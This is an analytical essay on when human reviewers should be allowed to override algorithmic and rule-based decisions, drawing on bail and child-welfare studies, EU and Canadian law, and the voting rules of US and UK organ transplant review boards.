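Many governments treat a human's power to override as the main protection against a bad algorithm. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict solely automated government decisions, so adding a person can be enough to make the algorithm acceptable.

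Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what policies requiring human oversight of algorithms expect of them. These policies then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and letting agencies and vendors blame front-line workers for errors they failed to catch. Rather than full automation, Green proposes that an agency explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

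The bail results support Green's claim about the typical reviewer, but child welfare provides some counterevidence. Call screeners in Allegheny County use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores in some cases, and a fully automated system would have acted on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

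The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. The Allegheny screeners had their own information about the family and could notice when a score did not fit it. The bail judges had the harder task of improving on a score that was working as intended. An institution could therefore reasonably allow overrides for suspected malfunctions but require much stronger evidence before letting reviewers override ordinary results.

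Green's worry about accountability still applies despite the Allegheny result. If screeners quietly work around a faulty tool, the agency may keep using it longer, and screeners will still miss some wrong scores. The agency should therefore also check the tool whenever a screener overrides a score because of a suspected malfunction.

### Running a pilot

An institution can test its reviewers before it gives them a permanent right to override. It should first write down which outcomes count, over what period, and which factors outside the rule reviewers may consider. If it waits, a reviewer can defend any bad result by claiming to have pursued a different aim.

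For each case, staff then log the rule's result, the reviewer's proposed override, her reasons, and the time she and the applicant spent on the request. Staff must complete the log before anyone knows whether the override will take effect. Because seeing a recommendation can change a person's decision, reviewers should record their own view of some cases before they see the rule's result.

The next step is to choose at random which eligible requests take effect. Imagine a city that uses a score to award places on a job-training course and wants as many people as possible to finish. A reviewer may propose swaps, each giving an accepted applicant's place to someone the rule rejected. She proposes 200, and a random draw selects 100 to take effect. Of the 100 people she brought in, 60 finish the course. In the other 100 cases, the applicants the rule chose keep their places, and 50 finish. Her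 choices did better by ten percentage points. The draw makes the two groups comparable, and because swaps don't change the number of places, she gains nothing from being more generous than the rule.

A draw would be wrong where refusing an override could do serious or irreversible harm. A court should not jail someone at random when the judge believes he should be free, and a child-welfare agency should not ignore a credible sign of danger to a child. There, the institution can instead assign cases to reviewers at random and estimate the missing outcomes, as in the bail study. An institution should correct obvious malfunctions at once and leave them out of any draw.

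Even 200 swaps are too few to judge one reviewer. The ten-point advantage has a standard error of about seven points, so it could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the city would need about 770 swaps. The bail judges averaged about 610 cases each over almost three and a half years and overrode the algorithm in 18% of them, or about 110. At that rate, one judge would need more than 20 years to make 770 overrides.

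The institution should therefore combine a reviewer's own record with what it knows about her colleagues. A standard method, which statisticians call shrinkage, estimates her true effect as

w × (her own result) + (1 − w) × (the group's average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ measures how widely true skill varies among reviewers, and s is the standard error of her result. Suppose that reviewers in the city do two points worse than the rule on average and that τ is three points. For the reviewer who seemed ten points better, w is 9/(9 + 49), or about 0.16. Her estimated effect is then roughly zero, so we don't yet have good reason to trust her overrides more than the rule.

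More data can change this, and skill seems to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after adjusting for statistical noise. The institution can give the reviewers with the best estimates a provisional right to override, then confirm it on new cases. The others would follow the rule except for malfunctions. The institution can also group overrides by reason and pool the results across reviewers. Several hundred overrides based on, say, recent medical treatment may show that this reason is useful long before anyone can tell which reviewer applies it best. If the fact proves useful and staff can record it reliably, adding it to the rule may be better than making exceptions for it.

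People may behave differently during a trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) examines how an experiment's design can affect judges' decisions, using a randomised trial of risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin. In the training example, a reviewer who knows that half her proposals will fail may propose more of them or take less care over each. Requiring full reasons before the draw should limit this, but probably won't eliminate it.

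A pilot is also likely to underestimate bribery, because a proposed override that depends on a random draw is worth less to anyone considering a bribe. Once reviewers have a permanent right to override, some who were honest in the pilot may be offered larger bribes. Where refusing an override does little harm, the institution can keep applying the rule's result to a small random share of approved overrides, perhaps one in twenty. If a reviewer's choices no longer do better than the rule's, the institution should suspend her right to override and find out why.

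## Deciding who may ask for an override and on what grounds

Once an institution has reviewers who improve on its rule's results, it must decide which requests to send them. Many complaints about those results call for a different remedy, and in those cases an override may help one person while leaving the cause of the error in place.

### Four kinds of request

The simplest complaint is that the rule used a wrong fact, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a date of birth. The remedy is to correct the record and rerun the rule. Nobody has to judge what the applicant deserves, so a bribe can buy little except false evidence. The institution can guard against that by asking for the original document and keeping the old entry on file. But applicants report only the mistakes that hurt them. If 20 files in 1,000 contain an error and half of these errors favour the applicant, correction on request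 will fix at most the ten that hurt applicants and leave the other ten. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of files.

The proper use of an individual override is to correct a decision when every recorded fact is right but the rule's designers did not foresee the case. For example, a bail score might count two missed court dates against a defendant who was in a coma on both days.

If an applicant's argument would help many other people, the rule itself is at fault, and the institution should amend it for future cases. A quick test is whether the applicant can state the complaint without mentioning anything specific to their own case. Individual overrides are a poor remedy for a faulty rule because they help only the people who ask. An amendment is also less attractive to a briber because, on a waiting list for example, it moves up every rival with the same complaint. A hospital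 or company with many cases may still find an amendment worth lobbying for.

In an emergency, when serious harm would occur before anyone could finish the ordinary procedure, an official needs a temporary bypass. For example, transplant staff may skip candidates to keep a kidney from going to waste. The bypass should expire automatically. Someone must still work out afterwards whether a wrong input, an unforeseen case or a faulty rule caused the problem, to keep it from happening again.

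### Who may ask

Lawyers call the right to bring a request *standing*. The operator of a rule, such as a hospital or a caseworker, sees many cases and can notice errors that an applicant would never discover. But if only operators have standing, people's chances depend on who handles their case. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* describes significant differences between US hospitals and regions in how often they filed exception requests for children who needed a heart transplant. Operators who control access to the reviewers can also demand payment for forwarding a request.

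The affected person knows her own circumstances and has a strong incentive to report errors, but she also has an incentive to try weak claims, and people who have never heard of the procedure will not use it. A reasonable compromise is to have the operator file requests and give the affected person the right to go directly to the reviewers if the operator refuses.

Overrides on a waiting list also harm third parties. Moving a patient from ninth place to first puts eight people back one place. They have a reason to expose an improper override, but they rarely know about it, and each loses so little that objecting may not be worth the trouble. The institution could appoint someone to argue for the others on the list whenever reviewers hear a request. This would take time, and it makes less sense for a benefit without a fixed quota, where one person's override doesn't displace anyone.

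### Closed and open lists of grounds

The grounds for an override can be set out in a closed list, which names the only grounds reviewers may accept, or an open list, which also lets them act on any other good reason. With a closed list, a bribed official has to fit the request to a named ground and produce evidence for it, which an auditor can check. Applicants can also tell in advance whether they qualify, so fewer will probably file hopeless requests. But a closed list excludes cases nobody foresaw.

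Suppose the office that gained about $60,000 from overrides, with ten corrections worth $30,000 each, had an open list. A closed list would cover only six of the ten corrections but raise the chance of detecting a bribe from 5% to 15%. The smallest bribe an official will accept then rises from $5,000 to $15,000, so five or six of the 25 would-be bribers pay instead of 15, and improper overrides cost about $67,000. If the cost of pleas also halves to $30,000, the net gain is about $83,000, so the closed list is better even though it misses four more errors. It would be slightly worse than the open list if it covered only five corrections. If nobody checks the documents, detection stays at 5% and the closed list is worse than banning overrides.

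An institution can keep a short list of documented grounds for an override and add a catch-all ground, with a stricter procedure, for exceptional cases. Federal sentencing departures similarly combined listed and unlisted grounds. Each time reviewers use the catch-all ground, the people who maintain the rule should decide whether to add the reason to the list, write it into the rule or reject it in future cases.

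Some evidence suggests that guidance on grounds makes decisions more consistent. In 2020 the transplant network authorised a national review board for children's hearts, along with guidance on appropriate requests. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that hospitals have since differed less in their use of exceptions for the most urgent status. The network changed the reviewers and the guidance at the same time, so the guidance may explain only part of this change.

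### Sarah Murnaghan and the under-12 rule

In 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, was dying of cystic fibrosis and needed a lung transplant. The transplant network ranked candidates aged 12 and over by a score that reflected urgency and expected benefit. It ranked younger children separately, and they could receive an adult donor's lungs only after the older candidates in the same area had been passed over or declined. Twenty children under 12 were waiting for lungs in late May, according to East Idaho News' *Girl in Need of New Lungs Prompts Organ Transplant Policy Review*.

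Sarah's parents took their case to the press and then sued the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius. Quimbee's *Murnaghan v. United States Department of Health & Human Services* summarises their evidence that surgeons could transplant adult lungs into children under 12, and that children on the list were dying at a much higher rate than adults. On June 5, Judge Michael Baylson issued a temporary restraining order. According to UNOS (2013), the non-profit that ran the network, the order meant Sarah would compete with older candidates for adult and adolescent lungs without regard to her age. The network had called an emergency meeting for June 10 to consider suspending the rule, and Courthouse News quotes Baylson's view that it would be a tragedy if Sarah died before then.

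The network carried out the order by giving Sarah a second record with a false birthday, so that the software would treat her as a 12-year-old. This was a poor way to record an override, because an auditor who read only that record would conclude that the rule had worked normally.

Javier Acosta, an 11-year-old from New York City, obtained a similar order. At the June 10 meeting, the network's executive committee kept the age rule because it did not think the data justified a change. However, it let hospitals ask for a child under 12 to be considered as an adolescent too, with a national lung review board deciding each case (Lupkin, 2013, *Girl Prompts Small Change to Organ Transplant Policy*). The child would keep her place among the younger candidates. Sarah's parents applied the next day, and she received an adult's lungs on June 12. Courthouse News said it was unclear whether she was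 the sickest candidate on the regional adult list or whether the donor designated the lungs for her, so the order may not have decided who received them.

Sarah's first transplanted lungs failed, and surgeons gave her a second pair three days later. She went home in August. The court vacated its orders once the review board had approved both children's requests, according to Relias Media's *Ethics of judicial intervention in transplant decisions*. The network made the exception permanent in 2014.

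The age rule may well have been faulty. *Future prospects of pediatric lung transplantation* (2026) cites a study in which 22% of children died while waiting for lungs, compared with 14.4% of adults. That gap does not show how much harm the age rule did, because lungs small enough for a child are scarce under any rule. But the parents' complaint applied to every child under 12, so the right remedy was to review the rule for all of them.

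The court order was mostly a reward for publicity and legal help. It gave one named child an advantage that others under the same rule did not have, and the older patients she might displace were not parties to the case. The new review path partly corrected this, because any child's hospital could use it. But McCarthy (2013) reported in *US transplant group makes it easier for children to get lungs* that the committee acted in response to a public furor. The committee also treated a possible fault in the rule as a series of individual exceptions, and children still depended on a hospital willing to apply. Suspending the age limit for all the children on the list while the network gathered data would have dealt with the urgency without favouring families who could attract attention.

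### What the law already requires

The law may limit an institution's freedom to decide who can ask for an override and on what grounds. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards, but the legislature has more freedom to choose them.

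A company relying on contract or consent therefore cannot forbid overrides or let only its own staff request them. Random human reviews that nobody can request would not be enough either. The company can still let the automated result stand until the person asks for a review. A very short closed list of grounds is risky. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that, under guidance the authority issued in July 2025, reviewers are expected to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A list confined to data-entry mistakes would not meet that standard.

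Adding an official who merely approves the result does not avoid Article 22. *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024) discusses the SCHUFA case, in which a German credit agency had scored someone whom a lender then refused. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency that sells scores may therefore need its own override procedure, even though another company makes the final decision.

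In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the ban as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the European digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states settled their position in October 2026 but that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The United Kingdom already changed its version in 2025. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data are now allowed there by default, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. A complete ban on overrides therefore remains unlawful for those decisions.

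The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and the courts. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse a result. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that having a person present is not enough. Article 14 therefore rules out a design without overrides, though a review panel could probably hold the override power if it can act in time. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a simple points table may fall outside it.

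For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. The check protects much better against a false match than against a corrupt checker blocking a true match. If each checker has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, both will be corrupt in only 0.25% of cases. At least one will be corrupt in almost 10% of cases, and one is enough to block a true match.

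None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Canada goes further for its federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision, which rules out both a ban on overrides and a design in which the automated result stands unless someone appeals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this requirement as current. At the two lower levels, the system may decide alone, but the department must tell people how they can challenge the decision. Existing systems had until June 24, 2026 to comply with the latest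 version of the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

Departments have some influence over which level applies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores a system's risks out of 169 and deducts 15% if the department has taken most of the listed precautions. A system with 95 points would score 56%, which falls in the second-highest level, but the deduction would lower it to 48%, which falls in a level that doesn't require a human to make the final decision. The Directive also excludes software that applies clear legal criteria without replacing judgement, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers a formula based on officials' own judgement, but not an age limit of 18 written into a regulation.

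### Sorting five requests

The following requests are invented. The last one gives no reason to think that the rule made a mistake.

| Request | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A kidney patient's file gives the wrong year for the start of dialysis. | Wrong input | Check the clinic's records, correct the year and rerun the ranking. |
| A housing lottery gives a witness a flat next door to the man she testified against. | Unforeseen case | Grant an individual override and offer her a comparable flat. |
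| A benefits formula counts an insurance payout for a burnt home as income. | Fault affecting many cases | Amend the formula. |
| A child-welfare score is low, but the caller can see smoke coming from a flat where a toddler is alone. | Emergency | Send help immediately and review the score afterwards. |
| A senator asks the transplant network to move up a patient who has appeared on television. | None | Refuse, and record the senator's request. |

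The insurance claim is the hardest to classify, because the agency has heard from only one claimant. It should search its files for other payouts before deciding. If it finds any, it can recalculate everyone's benefits under the amended formula, including those of people who never complained.

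## Panels that need more than a simple majority

When a supermajority panel decides cases that the rule's designers did not foresee, no single official can sell an override, but honest applicants must also convince more people. Both effects apply at the US National Liver Review Board, which decides thousands of exception requests a year and requires four out of five votes for approval.

### The liver board's procedure

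People waiting for a liver have a score calculated from laboratory tests, called MELD for those aged 12 and over. A higher score means a greater risk of dying within 90 days and a higher place on the match run. The score can understate the risk to some patients, such as those with liver cancer, so a hospital may request a higher one. Software approves the request if the patient has one of nine listed diagnoses, meets the written criteria and accepts the standard score (McDermott, 2025, *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance*); otherwise, the National Liver Review Board decides.

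For each request, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) picks five reviewers at random from a pool that transplant hospitals appoint for one-year terms. Each reviewer has seven days to approve the request, refuse it or ask for it to be reassigned, according to OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines*. On the eighth day, the network replaces any reviewer who hasn't voted with another chosen at random. Two refusals defeat a request, and voting stops once the remaining votes cannot change the result. The board's chair can remove a reviewer who misses the deadline in more than 5% of cases over six months.

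Only the hospital, not the patient, can appeal, and it can do so three times. The first appeal goes back to the same five reviewers and again needs four votes, but the hospital can respond to the comments of those who refused. The second goes to an Appeals Review Team, which meets by weekly conference call. The network draws nine board members at random to serve on the team for a month, and at least five must join the call. Someone from the hospital may argue the patient's case, and approval takes a majority plus one. The last appeal goes to the network's liver committee, which sees the number and outcomes of the hospital's previous referrals. The guidelines require only a simple majority there, but by June 2025 the committee also required a majority plus one.

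"Majority plus one" is a poor way to write a threshold. It means four votes if five people join the call and six if all nine do, so the required share falls from 80% to 67%. In the June 2025 discussion, one member used the phrase to mean three votes out of five. Rules should state how many votes are needed for each number of voters.

If fewer than five members join the appeals call, the case moves to the next week. If too few join that call as well, the request is approved automatically. This default protects patients from a panel that fails to do its job, but it also lets reviewers who favor a hospital help it by staying away. If the default were refusal, reviewers could defeat a request by staying away, or demand payment to attend. Bringing in substitutes, as the network does for late votes, avoids both problems.

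### What a fourth vote changes

Suppose each reviewer approves a bad request, meaning one that deserves refusal, with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.8. If the reviewers decide independently and p is the chance that each approves, the chance of at least four approvals is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

A three-vote rule adds the chance of exactly three approvals, 10p³(1 − p)². The table also shows what happens if an applicant buys votes or if one reviewer always refuses, perhaps because he works for a rival hospital.

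| Request | Chance of approval with three of five | Chance of approval with four of five |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, all reviewers honest | 16% | 3% |
| Bad, one vote bought | 35% | 8% |
| Bad, two votes bought | 66% | 22% |
| Good, all reviewers honest | 94% | 74% |
| Good, one reviewer always refuses | 82% | 41% |

The fourth vote stops most of the bad requests that three votes would let through, but it also blocks about a fifth of all good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common bad requests are. Let b be their share of all requests, H the harm from approving one and G the benefit from approving a good one. The fourth vote matters only when exactly three reviewers approve, which happens to 13.2% of bad requests and 20.5% of good ones. Requiring it is better if

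0.132bH > 0.205(1 − b)G.

If H and G are equal, requiring four votes is better than requiring three only when more than 61% of requests are bad. If every bad request comes with one bought vote, 0.132 rises to 0.265 and the break-even share falls to 44%. An institution that trusts its reviewers and receives mostly sound requests should therefore require three votes. The case for four is much stronger when an institution expects bribery.

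The effect on bribery also depends on how many votes an applicant tries to buy. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of detection and a $100,000 penalty, an official wanted at least $5,000. Under the three-vote rule, buying one vote at that price raises a bad request's chance of success by 19 percentage points, so the bribe is worthwhile for anyone with a stake above about $27,000. Under the four-vote rule, it adds only five points, so the stake must exceed about $95,000.

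Buying four votes would cost $20,000 if each bribe carried the same risk as before. But if the discovery of any one bribe leads investigators to all four, each reviewer faces a 19% chance of being caught and will want about $18,500. The total is then about $74,000, far more than most applicants in the example would pay. This protection disappears if one person can deliver all four votes, as a senior doctor might if the reviewers depend on him for their jobs.

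A larger panel can reduce both kinds of error, but it requires more work. If six of nine reviewers must approve, a bad request passes 2.5% of the time and a good one 91% of the time. The liver board's reviewers handled about 5,300 first requests and renewals a year between 2020 and 2022, so adding four reviewers to each would have required up to 21,000 more votes a year.

Another remedy is to let a refused applicant try again before five new reviewers. With two attempts under the four-vote rule, a good request has a 93% chance of passing and a bad one 6%. This approves nearly as many good requests as one attempt under the three-vote rule, and far fewer bad ones. Sending the appeal to the same five people loses most of this benefit unless the hospital has new evidence or a better argument. The lung board's final appeal stage comes closer to a fresh hearing, because OPTN's *Lung Review Board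 Operational Guidelines* bar committee members who reviewed the case earlier from voting.

But the number of attempts needs a limit. Under the three-vote rule, a bad request sent to three fresh panels has a 41% chance of passing at least one, compared with 9% under the four-vote rule. Liver transplant hospitals have sometimes filed a new request after a refusal instead of appealing. The national board approved 56% of these new requests between 2020 and 2022 (Foutz 2022, *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*). Some hospitals had probably improved their evidence, and others may just have drawn more sympathetic reviewers.

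Patients who register at two hospitals can also receive different exception scores for the same condition. The board's subcommittee discussed letting the second hospital use the first one's score, but decided in September 2025 not to pursue the proposal. According to the OPTN meeting summary, members thought such cases were rare and worried that a patient's condition could change between the two listings. A simpler safeguard would be to show each panel any earlier decisions about the same patient.

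### From regional boards to a national one

Until May 2019, eleven regional boards reviewed liver exceptions. Foutz compares their last two years with two years under the national board, from February 2020 to February 2022. The diagnosis behind most requests is hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver.

| Measure | Regional boards | National board |
|---|---|---|
| First requests approved | 88.2% | 80.9% |
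| First requests refused | 6.3% | 16.1% |
| First requests approved automatically | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Renewals approved automatically | 26.4% | 69.3% |
| Mean time to a decision | 5.67 days | 4.10 days |
| Adult transplants through exceptions for hepatocellular carcinoma | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Adult transplants through other exceptions | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The approval figures include requests that no person reviewed. Among first requests that went to reviewers, the refusal rate rose from about 8% to 24%. Automatic approval can raise this rate even if reviewers are no stricter, because it removes the easy cases from review. But it can't explain the whole increase, because refusals also rose as a share of all first requests.

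These figures do not isolate the effect of the four-vote rule, because the national board was introduced along with more written criteria and a new way of setting exception scores. Exception scores had previously risen on a fixed schedule while a patient waited. The new system tied them to the median score of recent transplant recipients in the surrounding area, so an approved exception often gave a lower score than before. Among recipients with exceptions for conditions other than hepatocellular carcinoma, the median score at transplant fell from 30 to 27, while it rose from 29 to 30 among people without exceptions. The share of transplants through exceptions could therefore have fallen even if reviewers had approved every request.

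In February 2020, the network also began offering livers based on distance from the donor's hospital, and almost all of the second period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The shorter decision times are easier to interpret. They show that a four-vote rule need not be slow, at least when reviewers vote online and someone else votes in place of a reviewer who is late.

Differences between regions narrowed in absolute terms. Exceptions for conditions other than hepatocellular carcinoma had accounted for 11.3% to 22.7% of transplants, depending on the region, and later accounted for 4.1% to 8.3%. The highest region still had about twice the share of the lowest, so the national board didn't make regions equally likely to use exceptions.

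Much of the gain in efficiency came from removing decisions from the panel. In September 2020, the network let software approve any renewal for hepatocellular carcinoma that met the standard criteria and requested the standard score. The share of these renewals approved automatically rose from 46% to 90%. Automatic approval leaves no reviewer to bribe, although a hospital can still obtain an approval by falsifying the recorded facts.

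The OPTN (2025) summary lists wider automatic approval for liver cancer among the projects under discussion by the liver committee. At the committee's August 2025 meeting, members with experience on the cancer board said patients whose treated tumour had disappeared often asked to skip a six-month wait.

### What happened to the patients the board refused

Patients whose first request was refused died or became too sick for a transplant at a rate of 10 per 100 years of waiting under the regional boards (18 cases in 180 patient-years) and 20 under the national board (64 in 318). The ratio of the two rates is about 2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase. Foutz treats the increase as statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, but that test is too strict.

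The increase does not prove that the national board refused the wrong people. Patients without exceptions had a similar rate, about 18 per 100 patient-years, so those the board refused were not in unusual danger. But the refused patients received transplants only about half as often (38 versus 71 per 100 patient-years). The score may have understated some refused patients' needs, in which case the board should have approved them. Or most may have had moderate scores, while the comparison group included very sick patients who received livers within days. A fair test would compare refused patients with others who had the same laboratory score and never requested an exception.

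Foutz, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *The Pediatric National Liver Review Board*, followed 128 children whose requests were refused. Of these, 89 still received a transplant and only three died or became too sick for one. In nearly all cases, the panel refused because the hospital had asked for too many points or supplied too little information. A panel that can only say yes or no will refuse a request for 40 points even if 35 would be right. Letting reviewers approve a lower score would avoid some of these refusals, but hospitals might then ask for more than they expected to get.

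More recent figures suggest that the board's reviewers can tell stronger cases from weaker ones. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) covers 4,179 first requests that software did not approve, filed between July 2022 and July 2024. The board approved 84% and refused 15%, and hospitals withdrew the rest after approval. Compared with approved patients, those refused had almost three times the level of alpha-fetoprotein, a blood protein that signals more aggressive cancer, but their tumours were only slightly larger and more numerous. Scott Biggins, one of the researchers, sees this as evidence that automation has not gone too far. But he chairs the committee responsible for the policy, and a difference in averages cannot show how many individual refusals were mistakes.

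### The proposal to accept three votes

According to OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Subcommittee* (2025), the board's subcommittee considered in June 2025 whether to approve requests with "simply more than half" of the votes, or three of five. One member recalled that the four-vote rule was meant to ensure a supermajority, but said that accepting three votes would be more efficient. A member defended the four-vote threshold for the first appeal as an important high bar. Someone else replied that different thresholds for the first vote and the first appeal would make no sense.

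The subcommittee did not decide. Members rightly asked how many more requests a three-vote rule would have approved, but that cannot be worked out from approval rates alone. Very different voting patterns could produce the 84% approval rate for liver cancer. If every request had the same 85% chance of winning each reviewer's vote, about 14% of all requests would end with exactly three approvals, and a three-vote rule would reverse most refusals. If instead 84% of requests had a 97% chance with each reviewer and the rest had a 30% chance, fewer than 3% of all requests would end with exactly three approvals, and the lower threshold would change little.

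The network can settle this by counting past votes only if reviewers recorded all five in each case. Because voting stops after two refusals, some cases that might have ended three to two closed earlier. The network could ask reviewers to finish voting on a random sample of closed cases, then have specialists who don't know the result judge those with three approvals. If most of those requests were good, the lower threshold would be better unless the network had reason to suspect bribery or favours.

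The threshold did not change in the next few months. The subcommittee's September summary does not mention a change, and the OPTN agenda for the December 2025 meeting does not include the question.

The June meeting also discussed the 21-day limit on voting, after which a request can succeed because reviewers have not responded. Some members wanted to shorten it to 14 days. One worried that more requests would then go through without a vote, while the chair thought it wrong to penalise a patient for the board's failure. Few cases stay open that long. First requests that received a score because time ran out fell from 195 under the regional boards to six in the national board's two-year period.

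### Heart exceptions and the simple majority

Adult heart patients wait in numbered categories called statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. In October 2018, the network replaced three statuses with six and had exceptions reviewed by another region instead of the hospital's own. It wanted to stop hospitals from reviewing patients who competed with their own for hearts, and it expected exceptions to become less common.

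Golbus, Ahn and colleagues found in *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes during two heart allocation policy periods* that the share of heart transplants going to patients with exceptions rose from 10.0% under the old policy to 32.3% under the new one. Reviewers approved 95.7% of first requests for a given status under the new policy. Their earlier conference abstract, *Increase in Exception and Extension Requests for Higher-Urgency Patients* (2022), reported a similar rise, from 7.2% to 33.8%. The abstract describes the new reviewers as a national board, but each region's requests go to the board of one other region.

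The voting rules in OPTN's adult heart guidelines favour approval. A request succeeds if a simple majority supports it, if no majority forms within seven days, or if the chair fails to break a tie. A reviewer who does not vote therefore helps the applicant, but on the liver board a request fails unless four people vote for it. Heart patients also hold the requested status during the review, so a hospital has little to lose by asking.

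These rules may have encouraged requests, but they were not the only cause of the rise. The 2018 policy also changed the standard criteria, which left some seriously ill patients with a lower status than their doctors thought right. After the change, 53% of patients who joined the list with an exception were receiving intravenous drugs to support the heart, up from 14%. Golbus and colleagues conclude that the rise was not caused by doctors listing less sick patients.

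Researchers disagree about whether patients given exceptions needed a transplant as urgently as others in the same status. *Association of High-Priority Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality Among Heart Transplant Candidates* (Johnson, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) found that patients with exceptions had about half the risk of dying while waiting (hazard ratio 0.55). Golbus and colleagues found a clear difference only in status 1, where the ratio was 0.60, and none after adjusting for more patient characteristics. They suggest that patients who met the standard criteria for status 1 may have been at greater risk because more of them depended on machines that do the work of the heart and lungs.

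*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* also reports lower death rates among patients with exceptions in the two most urgent statuses. The lower death rate in status 1 is therefore fairly well supported, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Reviewers seem to have let some patients move ahead of others who were, on average, in greater danger.

Hospitals also differ greatly in how often they request exceptions. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that between October 2018 and May 2025, the share of a hospital's patients with a request ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of about 26%. Reviewers approved every request for 92% of the patients who had at least one. A panel that approves nearly every request does little to reduce these differences.

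### The British panel and the applicant's own vote

In the United Kingdom, patients who fall outside the standard criteria for a liver transplant can go to the National Appeals Panel. *Liver Transplantation* (2026), from NHSBT, the public body that runs organ allocation, keeps this route in place. The panel decides whether a patient may join the waiting list, and approval doesn't by itself give priority over others on it.

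During the panel's first decade, from 2011 to 2020, each of the country's seven liver transplant centres had one vote, except that the centre making the appeal could not take part. Approval required four of the other six votes. With the same chances as before, a bad request would pass 7% of the time and a good one 90%. If the applicant's centre could vote for its own patient, it would need only three of the other six votes, and a bad request would pass 26% of the time. Barring the applicant is therefore an easy and effective protection that any panel drawing its members from applicant organisations should adopt.

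For the most urgent patients, centres had 12 hours to respond, and an appeal succeeded if four approved or if no more than two objected. The two tests give the same result when all six centres answer. But if two stay silent, an appeal can pass with two votes in favour and two against. This is a reasonable risk when a patient may die within days, but the panel should record such approvals separately, because they have fewer than the usual four votes in favour.

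The panel approved 128 of 149 appeals, or 86%. A high approval rate can mean that reviewers are lenient or that centres appeal only for strong cases. Of the adults who received a transplant after an appeal, 90% were alive five years later, which suggests that the panel was not approving hopeless cases. The survival rate does not show whether other patients on the list would have benefited more.

### Reviewers who think alike or trade favours

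The calculations so far assume that reviewers make independent mistakes. But all five read the same account from the same hospital, and a persuasive but misleading account may fool them all. Suppose that in a quarter of cases the reviewers all vote the same way, so the panel is no better than a single reviewer. Requiring four votes instead of three then cuts a bad request's chance of approval only by half, from 20% to 10%. With independent mistakes, it cuts that chance by about four-fifths, from 16% to 3%.

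Reviewers should therefore vote before they see one another's comments, and at least one should check the original records instead of relying on the hospital's summary. Mixing specialties also helps. The liver guidelines encourage hospitals to appoint both surgeons and hepatologists (doctors specialising in the liver). Clear written guidance also makes votes more alike, but it does this by helping each reviewer reach the right answer, so institutions should not avoid it to keep votes independent.

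Favours are harder to prevent, because most reviewers work for hospitals that also file requests. A reviewer may approve a bad request in the hope that a colleague will do the same later. Random assignment makes such a bargain unreliable. If a tenth of the pool would approve anything from a friendly hospital, a bad request's chance of approval rises from 3% to about 7% under the four-vote rule and from 16% to 27% under the three-vote rule. Favours are much easier to return on a small fixed panel, where the same centres judge one another year after year.

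The heart boards use another safeguard. According to OPTN's *Review boards*, no two regions reviewed each other's requests from October 2025 to September 2026. Region 1 sent its requests to region 6, for example, and region 6 sent its own to region 9. A region that wanted leniency in return for its own would have had to rely on a chain of other regions.

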